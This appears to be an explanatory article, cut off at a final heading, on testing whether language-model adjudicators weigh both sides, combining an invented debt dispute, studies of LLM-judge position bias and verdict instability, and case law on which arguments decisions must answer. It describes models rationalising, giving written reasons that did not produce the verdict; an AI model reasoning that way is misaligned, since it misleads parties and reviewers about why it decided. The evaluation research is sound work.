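# Testing whether AI decision-makers weigh both sides' arguments

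## What it means for a model to weigh both sides

An adjudicator hears both parties to a dispute and then decides between them. Judges, arbitrators, tribunals and many officials do this work. Since about 2023, some of them have begun to use large language models for part of it. These are programs trained on huge quantities of text to predict how a text continues. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish lawyers, mentions an American arbitration service where the model leads and a human validates its output. The article also mentions an award, apparently drafted largely by an AI, that courts in Quebec annulled.

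The adjudicator is the person or model that has to decide. A side's submission is everything it puts forward, and it contains one or more arguments. Researchers call a language model in the adjudicator's role an LLM judge. They use the same name for a model that picks the better of two chatbot answers, and much of what they know about LLM judges comes from that simpler task.

A model's written decision will usually name the arguments on both sides, but even a close reading of it does not show whether those arguments affected the verdict.

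### An invented case

The following dispute is invented. A builder finished an extension in May 2018, never received the last $18,000 of the price, and sued the homeowner in September 2025. The law of the place allows six years for such a claim. The homeowner makes three arguments:

- **D1:** the claim is out of time.
- **D2:** the parties signed a settlement in 2019 that ended the claim.
- **D3:** payment would be a hardship, because the homeowner has lost a job.

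D1 and D2 are complete defences, so either one defeats the claim if it succeeds. D3 is legally irrelevant, since being short of money does not cancel a debt. The builder replies that the homeowner acknowledged the debt in an email in 2021, which restarted the six years, and that the settlement covered an earlier job. The adjudicator has to say whether the homeowner must pay.

### From two submissions to a verdict

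A model receives the dispute as one long text, the prompt. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 model set-ups as judges in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. Each prompt contained the facts, the legal question, the arguments for each party, and an instruction to decide as a court in the relevant country would and to put only the winner's name on the last line of the answer. One party's arguments have to come first, and Suttle and Lillis chose the order at random.

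The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works through them in sequence. In the usual design, what it computes at one token can draw on earlier tokens and never on later ones. At the end of the prompt it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the prompt asks whether the homeowner must pay, yes or no. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that turns the probabilities into a single number, and *Auditing the Judge* treats that number as the thing to study, in preference to the verdict itself. Adapted to the builder's case it reads:

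p(pay) = q(yes) / (q(yes) + q(no))

Here q(yes) is the total probability of all tokens that express "yes", and q(no) is the total for "no". If q(yes) is 0.48 and q(no) is 0.12, then p(pay) is 0.80. The calculation excludes the remaining 0.40, which belongs to tokens that express neither answer.

The verdict that a user sees is one draw from this distribution. With p(pay) at 0.80, about one yes-or-no verdict in five would let the homeowner off. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At zero, the software takes the most probable token, so a p(pay) of 0.51 and one of 0.99 produce the same output. This discards useful information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a judge's single most probable judgment with the probability-weighted average of all its possible judgments. The average matched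 human preferences better in 92 of 120 comparisons.

Even at a temperature of zero, a model can give different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built a set of 500 two-party questions from real cases and put them to leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, at that setting. When asked the same question again, the same model sometimes named the other party as the winner. Anyone measuring the effect of an argument therefore has to allow for verdicts that change between runs even when the case stays the same.

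Many judges first write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought. The software still adds each new token to the text, so the verdict depends on the two submissions plus whatever the model has just written. By then, the probabilities are concentrated on one verdict. For GPT-4o choosing between two texts on one benchmark, Wang and colleagues measured an average spread (a standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.065 without a chain of thought and 0.002 with one. They attribute the drop to the model committing to one of several lines of reasoning it might have written. A probability of 0.998 at the end of a chain of thought therefore applies only to that chain, and a second run might favor the other party with equal confidence. Running the case many times and counting the verdicts shows how often each party wins.

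Counting also avoids a problem with the formula. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told small open models to answer with exactly one character. Three Qwen3 models would still have opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a verdict from the first token in those cases mostly returned whichever text came first. Some models also opened with one letter and then reasoned their way to the other, on up to 5.5% of the pairs where they opened with a verdict.

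### Mentioning, answering, depending

Mentioning an argument means stating that a party made it. Answering it means giving a reason for accepting or rejecting it. A verdict depends on an argument if removing or changing the argument would change the verdict or its probability.

A decision that says only "The homeowner pleads that the claim is out of time. The homeowner must pay" mentions the homeowner's argument (D1) without answering it. It would answer D1 if it also explained that the email of 2021 restarted the six-year period. Courts already expect decision-makers to do more than mention an argument. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that reasons which "summarize arguments made, and then state a peremptory conclusion" rarely help a reviewing court understand why the decision-maker reached its decision. The US Federal Circuit took a similar position in the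 NuVasive case. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, it held that a patent tribunal may not recite and reject one side's arguments without explaining why it accepts the other's.

Dependence is harder to see, because it concerns how the decision came about, and two decisions with the same wording can differ in it. One can write it as a difference:

dependence on D1 = p(pay) without D1 − p(pay) with D1

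Suppose p(pay) is 0.30 on the full file and deleting D1 raises it to 0.75. The verdict then depends on D1, whether or not the written decision discusses it. Suppose also that deleting D3, the hardship plea, raises p(pay) from 0.30 to 0.38. The homeowner still wins, but the plea had some influence when it should have had none. Dependence on an argument is therefore not good in itself. A sound adjudicator's verdict responds to D1 and D2 but not to D3, even if the written decision mentions all three.

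Some direct evidence suggests that a model can recognise the other side's case without reflecting it in its verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models factual claims with evidence attached and a choice of four verdicts, including one for conflicting evidence. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, the models still chose one side in 21% to 48% of cases. Xu then asked them, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two models that passed the study's validity checks for this question answered yes for about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had given a one-sided verdict, and for fewer than 12% of the claims where a one-sided verdict was right. However, spotting a conflict when asked about it is easier than registering it unprompted while deciding. Xu also relies on the dataset's labels, which no independent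 check has confirmed.

### Rationalisation

To rationalise is to give reasons for a verdict that those reasons did not produce. Even good reasons are rationalisations if the verdict would have been the same without them.

Schwitzgebel (2007), in the blog post *What is rationalization*, compared two accounts of rationalisation. On the "goal" account, people rationalise when their reasoning aims to justify a particular conclusion. On the "predetermination" account, they rationalise when something else determined the outcome of their reasoning, largely regardless of how good the reasons were. Schwitzgebel preferred the predetermination account because someone can have a goal and still reason honestly, such as a person who hopes to find that asking out a co-worker is permissible but would have dropped the idea had it been wrong. A reader objected that predetermination without a goal is just bad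 reasoning, and Schwitzgebel admitted to having no really good example. The predetermination account is still more useful for models, since a tester can vary the reasons and see whether the verdict changes without having to decide whether a language model has goals.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, offered two tests for rationalization. Under test A, the person would have stayed about as confident without the stated justifications, whether they found another justification or gave up on justifying the conclusion. Under test B, the same justifications would not have seemed good enough if the person had not already favoured the conclusion. Both tests can be applied to the builder's case. Suppose a model finds for the builder and cites the 2021 email. If the email is deleted and the model still finds for the builder on some new ground, its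 behaviour fits test A. If the email stays but something irrelevant changes, such as which party comes first, and the model now finds the email too vague to restart the clock, its behaviour fits test B.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis call their tests diagnostic and deny that either one defines rationalisation. Test A needs particular caution with legal defences. If a model accepts both D1 and D2, deleting D1 doesn't change the verdict, because D2 still defeats the claim, and the model will cite D2 instead. Test A would flag this, though any honest judge would do the same. Such a verdict is overdetermined. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on what it is to believe something for a reason, compares the situation to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. Either the corner legs or the middle leg could hold the table up alone, and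 it would be odd to conclude that neither is supporting it.

When a model settles on its answer can also be a misleading sign of whether it weighed both sides. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the model's answer is fixed before the chain of thought begins, and calls that answer "pre-committed". But a model that has read both submissions may have taken D1 into account before it writes anything. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that people often reach a belief first and look for its grounds afterwards, and that this is often fine. It matters whether the considerations in the written reasons are the ones that fixed the verdict, not when they did so.

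A verdict can therefore be correct, come with excellent reasons, and still be a rationalisation. Philosophers debate this through a story that Lehrer published in 1971. All the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone believes the client also committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards and believes the client is innocent of the eighth because the cards point to it. The lawyer then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that does prove innocence. But the crimes are so grisly, and the wish to have caught the killer so strong, that only the cards, and not the proof, could have convinced the lawyer. Lehrer held that the proof could still give the lawyer knowledge. Goldman found this unconvincing if the belief rested on the cards alone. Bondy and Carter report in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*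 that the case has divided epistemologists ever since.

Lehrer's side is harder to defend in adjudication. The Supreme Court of Canada does not let a reviewing court overlook a decision's flawed basis just because the outcome might have been reasonable. Cards that are right about one client will also be wrong about another. If the builder's email turns out to be a forgery, D1 is plainly good. A model that always sides with the party whose submission comes last will then reach the right result when that party is the homeowner, and it can write an impeccable paragraph on limitation periods. A test of accuracy would mark this as a success, even though the same model would order the homeowner to pay if the builder's submission came last.

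### Open to argument, but not ruled by the advocate

Suttle and Lillis explain why a judge who responds more to argument is not always better, even if we want decisions to depend on good arguments. The old principle *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side", requires the decision-maker not only to let both parties speak but to be open to persuasion by each. But the decision also has to be the judge's own. A judge who always agrees with the most convincing advocate decides the case for whichever party could afford that advocate.

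Persuadability is how much the verdict in a given case depends on who argues a side. Some of it may be healthy. Suttle and Lillis point out that one advocate can beat another by raising a point the other missed, or by making the same point more convincingly. If a capable lawyer for the homeowner finds the settlement and a poor one overlooks it, a verdict that changes with the lawyer is rightly responding to D2. The change is harder to defend if both lawyers plead D2 and only the elegance differs. A competent judge should reach the same answer to a straightforward question however well each side argues. Advocacy can influence the verdict most on hard questions, where experts disagree and there is no agreed answer to check against. All 20 set-ups that Suttle and Lillis tested were persuadable to some degree.

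A low persuadability score doesn't guarantee quality either, because the score alone doesn't show why a model resisted a strong advocate. The model may have analysed the case for itself, or it may be unable to tell good arguments from bad and decide by position or at random.

### Four failures

A model can fail to weigh both sides in at least four distinct ways.

A model can ignore one side. If it ignores the homeowner, replacing the homeowner's submission with a page of nonsense would not change p(pay). A single case seldom proves this, since a hopeless submission should make no difference anyway. The evidence is stronger when the homeowner submits a complete defence that the other side cannot answer and the verdict still does not change.

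A model can decide before hearing the second side. It reads in sequence, so its processing of the builder's submission does not take account of a homeowner's submission that comes later. This does no harm by itself, because the model gives its verdict after reading both, and human judges also form first impressions. The model fails to weigh both sides when later argument cannot change its early view. Suttle and Lillis write that a decision-maker who has reached a conclusion before hearing from one party cannot provide a fair hearing.

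A model's verdict can depend on the order in which the two texts appear. Researchers call a systematic preference for one place in the prompt position bias, and they measure it by swapping the texts and counting how often the verdict flips. Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case when they forced verdicts from a judge. On 924 pairs where the judge would not have opened with a verdict, the forced verdict flipped 829 times, and in all but two of those the judge picked whichever text came first, both before and after the swap.

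The model can also be swayed by rhetoric when it should decide on legal content. The homeowner's lawyer might describe the lost job so movingly that D3 changes the result, or might argue a weak version of D1 in the style of a senior barrister.

These failures can look alike. A model that decides based on the first submission alone and a model that favours whichever party comes first will both tend to change their verdict when the parties are swapped. A weak first submission can distinguish them, because the model that decides on its content may rule against the party who made it, while the model that favours the first position will still rule for that party.

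## Which arguments the law requires a decision-maker to answer

Losing parties often complain that the judge, tribunal or official never answered their arguments. Higher courts cannot uphold all of these complaints, because lawyers raise far more points than anyone could usefully discuss, so the courts have had to work out which arguments a decision must answer. Anyone testing a model has to do the same. A model that orders the homeowner to pay without addressing the limitation defence (D1) has left out something it needed to decide, but omitting the hardship plea (D3) may be what a good judge would do.

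### English courts and tribunals

The modern English cases start with *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, a dispute over a flat that reached the Court of Appeal in 1999. According to O'Hanlon (1999), in *Friday Law Report*, the buyers had relied on a valuation that reported no apparent hazards. When they tried to sell, another surveyor from the same firm found structural movement, and their purchaser withdrew. They sued over the first valuation, and the deciding question at trial was whether the flat was already subsiding at that time. Each side called an expert valuer and an expert engineer. The judge preferred the defendants' experts without saying why, and the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. According to *A Duty to give Reasons?* (2000), nobody disputed that the evidence allowed the judge's conclusion. The judgment ran to 29 pages, according to Hill (2026), in *Court / Tribunal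 duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, but its length did not make up for the missing explanation.

Lord Justice Henry explained in *Flannery* that how much a judge has to write depends on the kind of dispute. If the only question is which witness is telling the truth about an event, it may be enough to say which one the judge believes. If the two sides have exchanged reasons and analysis, as experts do, the judge must "explain why he prefers one case over the other". For example, if the homeowner denies ever sending the 2021 email, a judge could settle that by saying that the builder's account was more believable. If the parties disagree about whether the wording of the email acknowledges the debt, the judge has to say why one reading is better.

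*Flannery* encouraged so many appeals about inadequate reasons that the Court of Appeal later wrote of a cottage industry. In *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), the court heard three such appeals together and tried to settle how fully judges must explain their decisions. Under the judgment, which Hill quotes at length, the parties must be able to see "why one has won and the other has lost". A judge need not address every argument or list everything that counted in assessing the evidence, but must identify "the issues the resolution of which were vital to the judge's conclusion" and explain how they were resolved. If the losing party, knowing the evidence and the submissions, can understand the result, it should not appeal over the reasons. The court dismissed all three appeals, although two involved conflicts between experts, as *Flannery* had.

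Tribunals and ministers work under a similar rule. In *Re Poyser and Mills' Arbitration* (1963), Mr Justice Megaw held that a statutory duty to give reasons meant intelligible reasons that "deal with the substantial points that have been raised". Legal Action Group's *Adequacy of reasons*, from a textbook on tribunals, also cites *Bolton*, a planning case in which the House of Lords required a minister to state a conclusion on the "principal important controversial issues". Lord Lloyd thought it an unjustifiable burden to make the minister answer "every argument, however peripheral". The textbook adds that a tribunal need not deal with an issue if its decision on another makes that issue redundant, which matters whenever a party has several defences.

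### The European Court of Human Rights

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and the court in Strasbourg reads it as requiring reasoned judgments. In the leading case, *Ruiz Torija v Spain* (1994), a landlord sued to evict the tenant of a bar, and the tenant argued, among other things, that the claim had been brought too late. A Spanish appeal court ended the lease without mentioning the time limit. The Strasbourg court accepted that Article 6 does not call for "a detailed answer to every argument". But it found a violation because the time-limit argument would have defeated the claim if it was valid, and nobody could tell whether the Spanish judges had rejected it or neglected to consider it. The court also found a violation in *Hiro Balani v Spain*, a trade mark case in which the Spanish Supreme Court had not addressed one party's claim to an earlier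 trade name.

In *García Ruiz v Spain* (1999), by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights found it adequate that an appeal court had endorsed the lower court's reasons.

In *English v Emery*, the Court of Appeal found this case law no more demanding than its own rule. In the passage Hill quotes, it read the Convention as requiring a judgment to show that the court addressed the essential issues and how it resolved them, but not to explain why the court preferred one contention, or one piece of evidence, to another. *Flannery* required an English judge faced with two sets of experts to explain that preference.

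### Canadian tribunals

Canada's rule for officials and tribunals comes from the Supreme Court's December 2019 decision in *Vavilov*. Reasons must "meaningfully account for the central issues and concerns raised by the parties". Decision-makers need not respond to every argument, but if they fail to grapple with a central one, a reviewing court may doubt that they were alert to the matter before them.

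The Federal Court of Appeal applied this less than two months later in *Angela Walker v. Attorney General of Canada* (Gleason, 2020), which reviewed a labour board's decision to uphold a federal employee's dismissal. Walker's main defence was a genuine fear of a subordinate. Walker argued that many of the acts that led to the dismissal were attempts to protect staff from that person or reactions to managers who had not dealt with the problem. The board had to decide whether dismissal was too harsh, and an employee's state of mind bears on that, particularly when the employee has long service and a clean record. But the board never decided whether the fear was genuine, and it wrote elsewhere in its decision that doing so was not its role.

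Gleason held that it was "precisely its role". The judge cited paragraphs 96 to 98 and 127 to 128 of *Vavilov* and reasoned that ignoring a fundamental argument can leave a decision without transparency and intelligibility. The fear was fundamental to the defence, relevant to what the board had to decide, and could have changed the outcome. The court sent the case to a different member of the board. It did not ask whether the fear *would* have changed the outcome, because it could not tell how much weight the board would have given the fear.

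In *Newfoundland Nurses* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld an arbitrator's decision that nurses who became permanent staff could not count their earlier casual work towards extra holiday. A lower court had thought the arbitrator's reasons inadequate, but the Supreme Court held that reasons need not include every argument that a reviewing judge would have liked to see. The Court later relied on this case in *Vavilov*.

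### Australia, where the argument has to be a good one

The Australian test comes from *Dranichnikov* (2003), a refugee case. The applicant claimed to belong to a group of Russian businessmen who had publicly criticised the authorities for failing to act against crime. The tribunal asked only whether Russian businessmen in general faced persecution. The High Court of Australia held that the tribunal had not responded to the applicant's actual claim. Later courts cite the case for the rule that a tribunal makes an error of law if it fails to respond to "a substantial, clearly articulated argument relying on established facts".

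*Bis Industries Limited v Dale* (Rangiah, 2017) illustrates the extent of the rule. Dale drove road trains, injured an elbow at work, and returned to lighter duties. The employer then dismissed Dale for smoking on site. When Dale claimed weekly compensation for incapacity, the employer argued that a worker dismissed for misconduct had no right to it, because otherwise an injured worker would be better off than an uninjured one dismissed for the same misconduct. A tribunal summarised this argument but awarded compensation without answering it.

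In England or Canada, that omission might have been enough to overturn the decision. Rangiah then considered whether the argument was right, because under Australian case law a tribunal makes no error of law by leaving out a submission that could not have affected the result. Rangiah found that the employer had confused wages with compensation. A dismissed worker with an injured elbow still has the injury, and so cannot look for another job at full capacity as a healthy worker could. Dismissal could be relevant to the amount of compensation, but it did not automatically reduce it to nothing. The tribunal's decision was therefore valid even though it had not addressed the argument.

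The employer won the appeal anyway. The tribunal had found that Dale could earn nothing in suitable work. Its only reasons were that Dale should not use the injured arm and that driving had required both hands. It had not addressed evidence that Dale had been driving automatic vehicles for up to four hours a day while on lighter duties. That evidence, unlike the argument about misconduct, bore directly on the sum the statute required the tribunal to calculate.

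### American agencies and sentencing judges

American law has no single rule. For federal agencies, the case usually cited is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, mainly because it expected drivers to detach the belts. The Supreme Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". Even if the belts were useless, the agency could have required airbags, and it had not considered doing so. The court added that agencies need not discuss every conceivable alternative. *State Farm* fits the builder's case only loosely. An agency making rules hears from many people, so courts ask whether it overlooked part of a policy problem, and it doesn't have to answer any particular opponent.

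Criminal sentencing is closer to a dispute between two parties. In *United States v. Cunningham* (2005), a defendant convicted of selling crack cocaine asked for a lower sentence, mainly because of a long history of psychiatric problems. The trial judge did not address this argument. Judge Posner, writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, sent the case back because a judge who does not mention a legally recognised ground that has some factual basis has probably made a mistake. He added that judges can, and should, skip arguments that clearly have no merit.

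Two years later, in *Rita v. United States*, the Supreme Court accepted a much thinner explanation than Posner might suggest is needed. The defendant had asked for leniency because of his poor health, his military service and the danger he might face in prison. The trial judge heard these arguments and called a sentence within the official guidelines "appropriate". The Supreme Court found this brief explanation sufficient because the arguments were simple and the record showed that the judge had listened to them.

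### Arbitration: an issue or only an argument

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private tribunal decide their dispute, and courts do not correct most of its mistakes. Section 68(2)(d) of the English Arbitration Act 1996 allows a challenge if the tribunal failed "to deal with all the issues that were put to it" and this has caused, or will cause, substantial injustice. CMS's *Successful challenge to arbitral award for serious irregularity* reports that only 4% of section 68 challenges succeed.

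O'Sullivan (2026), in *Indus Powertech Inc v Echjay Industries Private Limited*, upheld one of them in the Commercial Court. Echjay, an Indian manufacturer, had the exclusive right to supply Indus, an American company, with metal parts from India. Indus bought some from a rival, and a three-member tribunal awarded Echjay about $4.1 million in lost profits on two shafts and four gear parts. Indus had objected that Echjay had no spare capacity to make the shafts and needed two years to prepare production of the gear parts. Echjay's expert said preparation would take seven months. The tribunal allowed damages for only a two-year period, so each objection could have reduced the lost profits on the parts it concerned to zero, and together they covered the whole sum. The tribunal summarised both objections in its 308-page award but decided neither.

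The court asked four questions:

1. Was the point an "issue"?
2. Did the party put it to the tribunal?
3. Did the tribunal fail to deal with it?
4. Has the failure caused substantial injustice, or will it?

An issue is a question the tribunal must answer before it can fairly decide the claim, and an argument is a reason for answering that question one way or the other. Echjay's capacity to make the shafts was an issue. Indus had tried to prove that Echjay lacked the capacity, using studies of how heavily Echjay was using its machines, but the studies were only evidence on the issue. O'Sullivan wrote that the tribunal could have ignored the studies but not the question of capacity.

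The same distinction applies to witnesses. If two people dispute what they agreed at a meeting, the issue is what they agreed. The claim that one of them is a liar is an argument, even if the whole case depends on it, and the tribunal does not have to say why it believed the other.

The line is harder to draw than these examples suggest, because a large issue can usually be split into smaller ones. Echjay's lawyers argued that the real issue was the amount of damages and that capacity was just one consideration in working it out, though they conceded that the concept of an issue was slippery. O'Sullivan rejected the argument, citing a case between Petrochemical Industries and Dow Chemical. The broad issue there was whether certain losses were too remote from the breach of contract to be recoverable, which included the question of whether one company had assumed responsibility for the other's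 extra funding costs. The court treated that question as an issue, and almost the whole claim could have depended on it, even though one could also call it a mere reason for finding the losses recoverable. The test O'Sullivan found most helpful is whether the point would belong on a properly drafted list of issues for a trial, one that is detailed but not excessively so.

The list is imaginary, and a point's absence from the parties' real list is not decisive. Indus did not mention capacity in its 708 pages of submissions before the hearing, and the parties' 432-page schedule of issues omitted it too. The point was still put to the tribunal, because it emerged when the experts disagreed, nobody objected, and both sides argued it in closing.

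A party can still raise a point too late to require an answer. In *Seacrest v BCPR* (2025), a company first disputed an exchange rate in its written closing submissions. Hogan Lovells explains that, given the tribunal's directions and the company's earlier case, the tribunal was entitled to treat the rate as agreed unless the company applied in time to amend. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Section 68 challenge* reports that the court dismissed the company's challenge. Whether a tribunal must answer a late point depends largely on the type of point and how the other side reacts. In *RAV Bahamas*, which O'Sullivan discusses, a party argued only in closing that an option to renew a lease was illusory. The Privy Council held that the arbitrator had to deal with this argument because it was a pure point of law and would have removed three of the six years of damages.

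Once a tribunal has dealt with an issue, a party cannot challenge the award under section 68(2)(d) over whether it did so "well, badly or indifferently". In a 2019 case between Pakistan and Broadsheet, an asset recovery company, a tribunal had awarded more than $21 million in damages without explaining how it valued the lost commission. The court held that inadequate reasons were not in themselves a serious irregularity, the law firm CMS reports. A tribunal can also deal with an issue without answering it, if its decision on an earlier point means the issue no longer arises.

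The Commercial Court upheld the award in *Eagle Bulk v Traxys* for that reason, a month before *Indus*. A ship had arrived in New Orleans with flooded holds and, according to the charterers, less petroleum coke than it had loaded. The owners argued that the missing weight was water and that the charterers had lost nothing. Stephenson Harwood's *Section 68 of the Arbitration Act 1996* (2026) explains that their challenge failed because the tribunal had decided the real issue, whether there was an unexplained shortage, and found that the owners had not proved that the difference was water. On those findings, their other arguments did not arise. 7KBW's *Eagle Bulk Pte Ltd v Traxys North America LLC*, from the chambers of the charterers' barristers, also explains that the challenge failed because the tribunal had dealt with the shortage, which was the issue.

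To show injustice, Indus needed only a reasonably arguable position and a realistic chance that success on the point would have changed the award. It did not have to prove that it would have won. O'Sullivan sent both issues back to the same tribunal, accepting that it might decide them in Echjay's favour.

Singapore's courts reach similar results on a different legal basis. They treat a failure to consider an important issue as a breach of natural justice, and the challenger must show that the breach caused prejudice. In *AKN v ALC* (2015), the Court of Appeal said that an arbitrator who overlooks an important pleaded issue has not applied their mind to part of the dispute and so has not heard that party. In *Front Row v Daimler* (2010), the court set aside an award because the arbitrator wrongly thought that a company had given up some of the grounds for its counterclaim, and dismissed the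 counterclaim without considering those grounds. O'Sullivan suspected a similar misunderstanding in *Indus*, where the tribunal seems to have believed that the parties agreed about capacity for the two shafts. In *TMM v Pacific Richfield* (2013), a dispute over the sale of a ship, the High Court upheld the award because a tribunal has to deal with the essential issues but not with every argument about them.

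### The homeowner's three arguments

Which arguments a decision can leave out depends on who wins and on what ground. The table assumes that each side has raised its points properly and has some evidence for them.

| Outcome | Needs an answer | Can go unmentioned |
|---|---|---|
| The homeowner must pay | The limitation defence (D1) and the settlement (D2) | Hardship (D3) |
| The homeowner wins because the claim is out of time | The builder's reply that the 2021 email restarted the six years | D2 and D3 |
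| The homeowner wins because of the settlement | The builder's reply that it covered an earlier job | D1 and D3 |

Either D1 or D2 would have defeated the claim, so an adjudicator who orders the homeowner to pay must have rejected both. Answering one does not answer the other. *Ruiz Torija* is close authority on D1, and both defences would plainly belong on a list of issues.

If the homeowner wins on D1, the settlement becomes redundant, and leaving it out does no harm. But the builder is then the losing party, and the builder's case on limitation rests on the 2021 email. A decision that reads only "more than six years passed, so the claim fails" does not answer that case. A tester who looks only for D1, D2 and D3 would miss the omission, and might wrongly mark the model down for leaving out D2.

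The law requires less of an answer to smaller points within a defence. Suppose the homeowner argues that the email was too vague to acknowledge the debt because it never mentioned $18,000. Whether the email restarted the limitation period is probably an issue, like the assumption of responsibility in the Dow case. The missing figure is an argument about that issue. An arbitral award could reject D1 by stating only that the email acknowledged the debt. An English judge would have to give some explanation, but might not have to address the missing figure.

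A decision can leave D3 unanswered in every system, because hardship is no defence to a debt. The same plea might need an answer in a different kind of case. Walker's fear mattered because the board had to consider what excused the conduct, and Cunningham's psychiatric history mattered because judges may take it into account in sentencing. If the homeowner asked for time to pay and the adjudicator had the power to allow it, the lost job would become relevant. A tester should therefore judge whether an argument is relevant by the question put to the adjudicator, not by how emotional the argument sounds.

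### What the systems share and where they differ

All of these systems base the duty to answer an argument on its importance to the outcome. This resembles dependence, but a court asks whether accepting the argument could have changed the result, while dependence concerns whether the argument's presence actually changed a particular adjudicator's verdict.

Legal systems treat bad arguments differently. Suppose D2 is hopeless because the settlement states on its first page that it concerns a garage built in 2015. An Australian court following Rangiah could look at the document, reject the defence and excuse the tribunal's silence. Under section 68, an English court would still treat D2 as an issue, because earlier cases require tribunals to deal with crucial issues even when the arguments on them have little merit. But the challenge would probably fail at the fourth question, because the homeowner's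 position was not reasonably arguable. A Canadian court would ask whether the defence could have changed the outcome, but *Vavilov* discourages it from supplying reasons that the decision-maker never gave.

They also disagree about what counts as an answer. An English court reviewing an arbitral award would accept "The settlement does not bar this claim" as enough. In a judgment, the same sentence might not be enough if the parties had argued in detail about what the settlement meant, because *Flannery* requires the judge to say why one side's case was better. A tester who uses the arbitration standard will pass many more decisions than one who uses the standard for judges, so testers need to choose between them before scoring.

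English law also requires a tribunal's reasons to be the ones that led it to its decision, not a rationalisation after the event, according to a Legal Action Group textbook. This is much harder to check, and the textbook notes that in practice it may be impossible to tell whether the stated reasons were the ones that influenced the tribunal.

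## How courts judge from the written reasons whether an argument was considered

A court reviewing a decision can infer what the judge considered only from the written reasons and the record of what the parties filed and said. It cannot make the judge decide the case again without one of the arguments. Suppose a judge orders the homeowner to pay and never mentions the 2019 settlement (D2). The judge may have overlooked it, thought it too weak to mention, or answered it indirectly while discussing something else.

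### What silence can mean

In *Gichuru v. Law Society of BC* (2010), British Columbia's Court of Appeal explained how to treat such omissions. A tribunal that does not deal with a critical issue has given inadequate reasons and acted unfairly if the omission leaves its reasoning unclear or prevents a court from assessing the decision. If the reasoning is clear despite the omission, the court asks whether the omission "is indicative of a substantive error by the tribunal". The Court of Appeal repeated this passage in *Erskine* (2014), a workers' compensation case excerpted in Alexi's *What is the legal test for a failure to explain the reasons*.

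A judge who wrote only "The homeowner owes $18,000 because the builder finished the work" would fall under the first rule, because no reader could tell how the judge had dealt with the settlement. If the judge instead wrote that the parties made no agreement about the extension after 2018, the reasoning would be clear and would rule out D2 without naming it. But if the file contained a signed settlement from 2019, the judge would probably have made a factual mistake, and the homeowner should complain about that mistake rather than about missing reasons.

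Courts will sometimes find an implied answer in the record. Cooper's *Guide to Reason Writing in Tribunals* (2015) quotes an English judge who thought tribunals could write less because the parties already know the documents and what each side argued. It also quotes a later judge who refused to let this justify a lower standard for tribunals than for courts. An implied answer must rest on something more specific than the verdict. An order to pay logically implies that both of the homeowner's defences failed, but in *Ruiz Torija* the Strasbourg court found the same kind of implication insufficient.

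Judges can disagree about what an omission means, as the Federal Court of Appeal did when it split two to one in *Canada (Attorney General) v. Zalys* (2020). Zalys had retired from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police with 1,398 hours of unused leave, which the force paid out at his "substantive salary". He wanted the payment to include service pay, a supplement based on length of service, which would have added $7,257.01. An adjudicator refused, reasoning partly that service pay was an "allowance" and therefore not salary. The adjudicator never mentioned that one of the force's manuals defined "allowance" in a way that favoured Zalys.

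The majority thought she should preferably have acknowledged it, but upheld her decision because Zalys had not made the definition central to his case and she had a separate ground for refusing, that "substantive" salary meant basic pay without additions. Justice Gleason, who had written the *Walker* judgment earlier that year, dissented. According to Lerners' *Just Be Reasonable* (2020), she regarded the finding about allowances as a key step in the reasoning, and the failure to address the definition as a "meaningful gap". The official digest, Federal Courts Reports' *Canada (Attorney General) v. Zalys* (2020), suggests that the separate ground did not persuade her because, if "substantive" only identifies an employee's permanent position, it does not settle whether the salary for that position includes service pay.

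The judges were in effect disagreeing about whether the decision was overdetermined. The majority thought the decision had two grounds, each enough to support it alone. Gleason thought the adjudicator needed to resolve the conflict between the definitions. Nobody could settle the disagreement by having the adjudicator decide again without the finding about allowances.

A decision-maker can also mention an argument and openly decline to decide it. In the High Court of Australia's *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022), the plaintiff was a South Sudanese citizen who had lost his visa after a prison sentence. He asked the government to restore it, writing that he would face persecution, torture and death if he had to return. An official noted this claim but refused his request. The official thought it unnecessary to decide whether Australia's international obligations prevented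 the plaintiff's return, because he could apply for a protection visa and the government would assess the question then.

The majority held that the official had to "read, identify, understand and evaluate" what the man had written, but could leave that question to the later application. His challenge failed. Justice Edelman dissented in a judgment titled "A sentence of death" (Honnery 2022, *Justice deferred*).

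The official's explanation makes it unlikely that anyone missed the claim, but shows much less about how carefully the official evaluated it. A model could easily write that it has considered the settlement and finds it unnecessary to decide its effect. A reader would then have to check whether the rest of the decision makes D2 unnecessary, which it does not if the homeowner has to pay.

### Sending the case back, adding reasons, or doing nothing

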